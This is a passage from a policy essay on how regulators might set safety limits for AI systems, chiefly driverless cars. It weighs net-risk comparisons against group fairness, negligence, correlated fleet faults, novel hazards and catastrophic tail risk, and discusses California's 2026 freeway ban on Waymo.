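Several of them come from the debate about driverless cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that causing less harm overall than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. They would require a driverless car to meet all of these criteria:

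- a positive risk balance, measured against people driving similarly equipped cars in similar conditions
- as little shifting of risk between groups as possible, and none onto vulnerable or disadvantaged people
- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person, and skill at avoiding other drivers' mistakes
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour
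- attention to ethics and fairness, including openness about crashes and clear responsibility for them.

The first criterion is stricter than it looks because it compares the automated car with a human-driven car that has similar equipment. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic braking reduces this to 81. If handing control to a computer then raises the rate by 11%, the automated car has about 90 crashes, which makes it 10% safer than the average car but more dangerous than the same car with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of a driver-supervised system had about 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

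The last criterion is partly about who takes the blame. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found serious problems with the company's safety culture, but only the test driver faced criminal charges.

### What makes a risk unreasonable

The usual legal test for car safety in the United States and the EU is "absence of unreasonable risk". American regulators consider how useful a product is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether a safer design is feasible. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes an engineering standard that instead defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves a lot to interpretation.

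This test cannot always override a comparison, because some rules define unreasonable risk by comparison. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found such definitions in a UN regulation on lane-keeping systems and an EU regulation on driverless vehicles. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars, takes a similar approach by listing positive risk balance as one of several grounds on which a developer can decide how much risk to accept. If the comparison settles what is reasonable, a car that passes it has no unreasonable risk by definition, so the test cannot override the result.

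Koopman and Widen treat positive risk balance and unreasonable risk as separate tests. Positive risk balance concerns total harm, whereas American regulators usually look for unreasonable risk in a particular feature, such as a camera that turns on too slowly. A car with a positive risk balance could therefore still have a feature that poses an unreasonable risk.

Favaro's *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* (2021) concludes that people in this debate misunderstand one another partly because positive risk balance can be interpreted in two ways. In Favaro's view, the two interpretations can complement each other but can also stand independently. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, draws on Waymo's experience and treats the approval of a new software release as a judgement about the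 remaining risk.

Keeping the tests separate seems better, because a car that drives well overall might still regularly fail to stop for children on scooters.

### When the incumbent is unacceptable

Car crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and no regulator would approve a new form of transport with that record. If driverless cars that were 10% safer replaced all human driving, they would still kill about 36,000.

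The argument for accepting the replacement, as with aspartame and saccharin, is that refusing it doesn't remove the incumbent. This argument is weaker when someone can withdraw the incumbent. Even when nobody can, a regulator can use the incumbent's poor record as a reason to demand further improvement after approving the replacement.

### When some people face more danger

Suppose driverless cars reduce a city's road deaths by 40%, from 100 a year to 60. Pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 35, while deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 25. A pedestrian's risk is then 75% higher, even though fewer people die overall.

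Koopman gives a national example in which people who can afford driverless taxis never die in them, while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so total road deaths would be about 22,600, far below today's 40,000. Pedestrians who couldn't afford the taxis would bear the extra danger and get none of the benefit. A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

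Some philosophers and lawyers object to adding up gains and losses across different people. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) compares cost-benefit analysis with standards that require either a safe level of risk or every feasible precaution. It also discusses the *separateness of persons*, the idea that a benefit to one person does not cancel a harm to another.

The obvious reply is that blocking the cars in the first example would save 15 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 55 other people, who are separate persons too. Many pedestrians also travel by car, and someone whose exposure matches the city's average would be 40% less likely to die if the cars were allowed. The extra danger to pedestrians is most unfair to people who rarely or never ride in the cars.

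Giving every group a veto would also block almost any change. If a regulator tests 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem worse off when none is. The regulator should therefore choose the groups in advance and focus on people who bear the risk without much benefit, such as pedestrians and road workers.

Even then, a rise in one group's risk is often a better reason to order a change than to ban the cars. Slowing them down near crossings might save most of the 15 pedestrians without losing the other benefits. If the company can fix the problem and won't, the regulator has a much stronger case for a ban.

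### When a person would be negligent

Courts don't let a good record excuse a particular act. Koopman and Widen argue that someone who saves a thousand lives is still not entitled to commit one homicide. They imagine a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing while a licensed driver sleeps inside. A person who drove like that could face a charge of negligent homicide, and Koopman and Widen would not excuse the computer because its fleet had halved the death rate. American regulators have already enforced traffic rules against software. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software let them roll through stop signs.

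Someone who cares only about injuries could reply that traffic rules are just a means of preventing them. Police enforce rules because they can't measure how dangerous each driver is, but a company with millions of miles of data can measure the danger directly. Some violations also make driving safer, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Koopman would allow justified exceptions like this one. If companies find a rule too strict in general, Koopman and Widen want them to lobby to change it rather than ignore it.

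A company can also misuse the idea of fault. Suppose its cars brake so unexpectedly that other drivers hit them from behind twice as often as they hit cars driven by people. The law may blame the driver behind every time, but there are still twice as many of these crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want a driverless car to do better than people on both the crashes it causes and all the crashes it is in.

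Dangerous behaviour can appear long before anyone is hurt, which is the best reason to limit conduct as well as crashes. California's regulators recently had to decide how to respond to one such case.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles attempting to block traffic on Interstate 280.

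Neither problem was entirely new. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV said the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. It concluded that the recurring incursions "pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo replied that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway driving outside California while it evaluated its cars' performance. Waymo had previously offered freeway rides in five areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

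The ban has no fixed end date. ABC News reports that Waymo must first provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo can't gather this evidence by driving empty cars on the freeways. In mid-November it was still running its taxis on surface streets and working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

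Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure leaves out freeways, so the DMV had no comparison to overrule when it imposed the ban.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Even if Waymo's cars had driven into 20 construction zones without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A car travelling at freeway speed among people on foot could easily kill several of them.

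The ban could do harm if Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways too, because some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead. People also drive into construction zones, and the DMV based its decision on repeated incidents, not on a comparison with how often people do the same. Still, the ban seems reasonable because earlier fixes had failed, the people at risk were workers who had not chosen to ride in the cars, and the DMV restricted only the roads where the problem had occurred.

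### When one fault affects every copy

Three cars from the same fleet entered the same closure, which three unrelated drivers would be unlikely to do. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of driverless cars at once. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent events could then be badly wrong.

Suppose a self-driving fleet causes 10 deaths in an ordinary year, while human drivers would cause 20 over the same distance. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a faulty update that kills 500 people. This adds 5 expected deaths a year, for a total of 15, so the fleet still passes the comparison. If the chance is 3%, the expected total is 25 and the fleet fails. But a fleet with a 3% chance each year has a 74% chance of going ten years without such a disaster, and its record would then look as good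 as the safer fleet's.

A company can reply that it can also correct a fault in every car at once. Human drivers sometimes get worse together too, as they did during the pandemic. In principle, a complete comparison would include rare disasters along with everyday crashes.

A regulator who can't reliably estimate the chance of a disaster may do better to require staged releases. If only 2% of the fleet gets an update in its first week, a fault that would have killed 500 people might kill about 10, however likely the fault was. Staged releases would also delay safety fixes, so the regulator would need an exception for urgent repairs.

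### When the hazard is new

Some vehicles have a remote driver who steers over a mobile connection. If the connection fails, the vehicle may brake hard by itself. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a human driver would rarely brake so hard without a visible reason. The resulting rear-end collisions would therefore add to the crashes that people already cause rather than replace them.

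Comparing the new system with the incumbent on this hazard alone is useless, because the incumbent's rate is so close to zero that almost any new system would fail. Comparing total harm avoids that problem but may give the company little reason to look for a better design. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* suggests an alternative based on ALARP, the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The company would have to explain why it couldn't reasonably use a different response to a lost connection.

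An injury from a new kind of crash is no worse than the same injury from a familiar kind, so it would be wrong to ban a system merely because its dangers are unfamiliar. If a remote-driven car prevents ten ordinary crashes for every one it adds, most people would be safer with it.

But a total includes only the harms someone thought to count. When a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine, it may harm someone in a burning building a mile away, and the taxi's crash record won't include that harm. A comparison between nurses and a medical chatbot might leave out the chance that someone hacks the chatbot and changes its advice to every patient. Nobody could do that to a nurses' phone line, so a regulator relying on the old service's records would have no reason to test for it. The regulator has to set limits on hazards like these by analyzing the new system.

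### When the harm is too large to average

Suppose one system kills 100 people every year. Its replacement normally kills nobody but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 5 million. The replacement halves the expected toll to 50 deaths a year, but many people would still refuse it.

A discussion paper by SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, notes that people often consider it inappropriate to multiply probability by damage for rare but very large harms, for example in the nuclear sector. Some of this reluctance may simply be fear of disasters, and acting on that fear could kill people. If the 1 in 100,000 figure were right, keeping the old system would lead to an average of 50 more deaths a year.

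The estimate probably wouldn't be right, though, because nobody can observe such a rare event often enough to check it. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 500. Engineers can learn from a car crash and fix the software before the next one, but they may not be able to do that after a catastrophe. A catastrophe can also destroy the hospitals, companies and governments that would otherwise help people recover.

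For this kind of harm, it makes sense to limit the worst outcome as well as the average. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk remaining after a developer takes precautions is limited only if there are credible limits on the harm the system can do. A developer could set such limits by restricting what the system can access or how many copies run, though this is harder with a model that anyone can download.

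### How safe people want driverless cars to be

People sometimes cite public opinion as a seventh reason for a strict limit. The best-known evidence is a survey that Liu, Yang and Xu published in *Risk Analysis*. They asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about driverless cars and others about cars with human drivers, so nobody had to say outright that machines should meet a higher standard. The researchers compared the risk levels that the same share of each group accepted.

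The results suggested that people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Koopman and Widen report that the cars would have to be about a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable.

Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% less harm. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is slightly larger than that, though nobody has yet shown a similar reduction in deaths. The stricter target would be almost impossible to verify. By RAND's calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate was a hundredth of the human rate. At five million miles a week, that would take more than a century.

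Survey results depend on the question asked. Nees's participants typically wanted a car that drove only a little better than they did. Koopman cites a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which a majority still feared for their safety with self-driving technology. That survey measured how widespread the fear is, but not how safe a car would have to be to overcome it.

A regulator shouldn't turn any of these figures directly into a legal limit. Someone answering a survey doesn't have to consider who will be injured while a safer car is kept off the road. Nolte and colleagues note that people accept some risks when they see enough benefit, and that their willingness can depend on how professionals describe the danger. Survey answers could also change considerably after a few years of safe operation or one terrible crash.

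But ignoring public opinion would also be a mistake. A backlash could delay a useful technology for years, and people who have to share the road with it deserve a say. *Acceptable Misalignment* distinguishes what society accepts from what is ethically acceptable, and argues that ethical acceptability depends partly on who bears a risk and who has the power to accept it. Pedestrians' views should therefore count for more than those of potential passengers, who can choose not to get in.

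### Three ways to combine the rules

The regulator can require an AI system to meet a fixed minimum standard and also be safer than the system it would replace. Koopman recommends a version of this based on *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for looking for an option that is good enough in every necessary respect rather than the best one. A car must meet every requirement, and an excellent result on one can't make up for failing another.

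Each extra requirement can delay a good system. Koopman lists eight requirements, and if an acceptable car had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 43% chance of meeting them all. Absolute limits should therefore cover specific dangers, such as driving into construction zones or spreading one fault across a whole fleet. A limit on average harm is more likely to block a system that is safer than what it would replace.

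Another rule compares the candidate with the incumbent separately for each affected group. In the city where total deaths fell from 100 to 60, the cars would meet this rule for passengers but not for pedestrians. Small groups provide little data, so the regulator would need to allow a margin for chance, or count injuries and near-collisions as well as deaths.

Temporary permission suits a system that is safer than a bad incumbent but still exceeds the absolute limit on harm. The successor to the unsafe medical system, for example, causes 4 harms per million uses instead of 8, but the limit is 1. If the old system would otherwise have stayed in use, a two-year permit for the successor would spare 80 people from harm at ten million uses a year.

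If the successor still causes 4 harms per million when the permit expires, withdrawing it could send people back to something worse, so the regulator will be tempted to renew the permit indefinitely. The regulator could instead require a large improvement for each renewal, perhaps halving the rate of harm, and cancel the permit as soon as a system that meets the limit becomes available. Halving the rate at two renewals would bring it down to 1 per million.

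The table shows which of the six reasons each rule addresses.

| Reason for a limit | Floor plus comparison | Comparison for each group | Temporary permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incumbent is unacceptable | Partly, but may keep it in use | No | Yes |
| Some people face more danger | Only if the floor protects them | Yes | No |
| A person would be negligent | Yes | No | No |
| One fault affects every copy | Yes, by limiting exposure | No | Partly, if few copies run |
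| The hazard is new | Yes, if someone identifies it | Partly, if it affects one group | Partly, by giving time to find it |
| The harm is too large to average | Yes | No | No |

Temporary permission is a poor choice for the last kind of harm because a catastrophe could happen on the first day. If a new AI model might help someone start a pandemic, its developer should have to meet the floor before release, even if the model is safer than everything already on sale.
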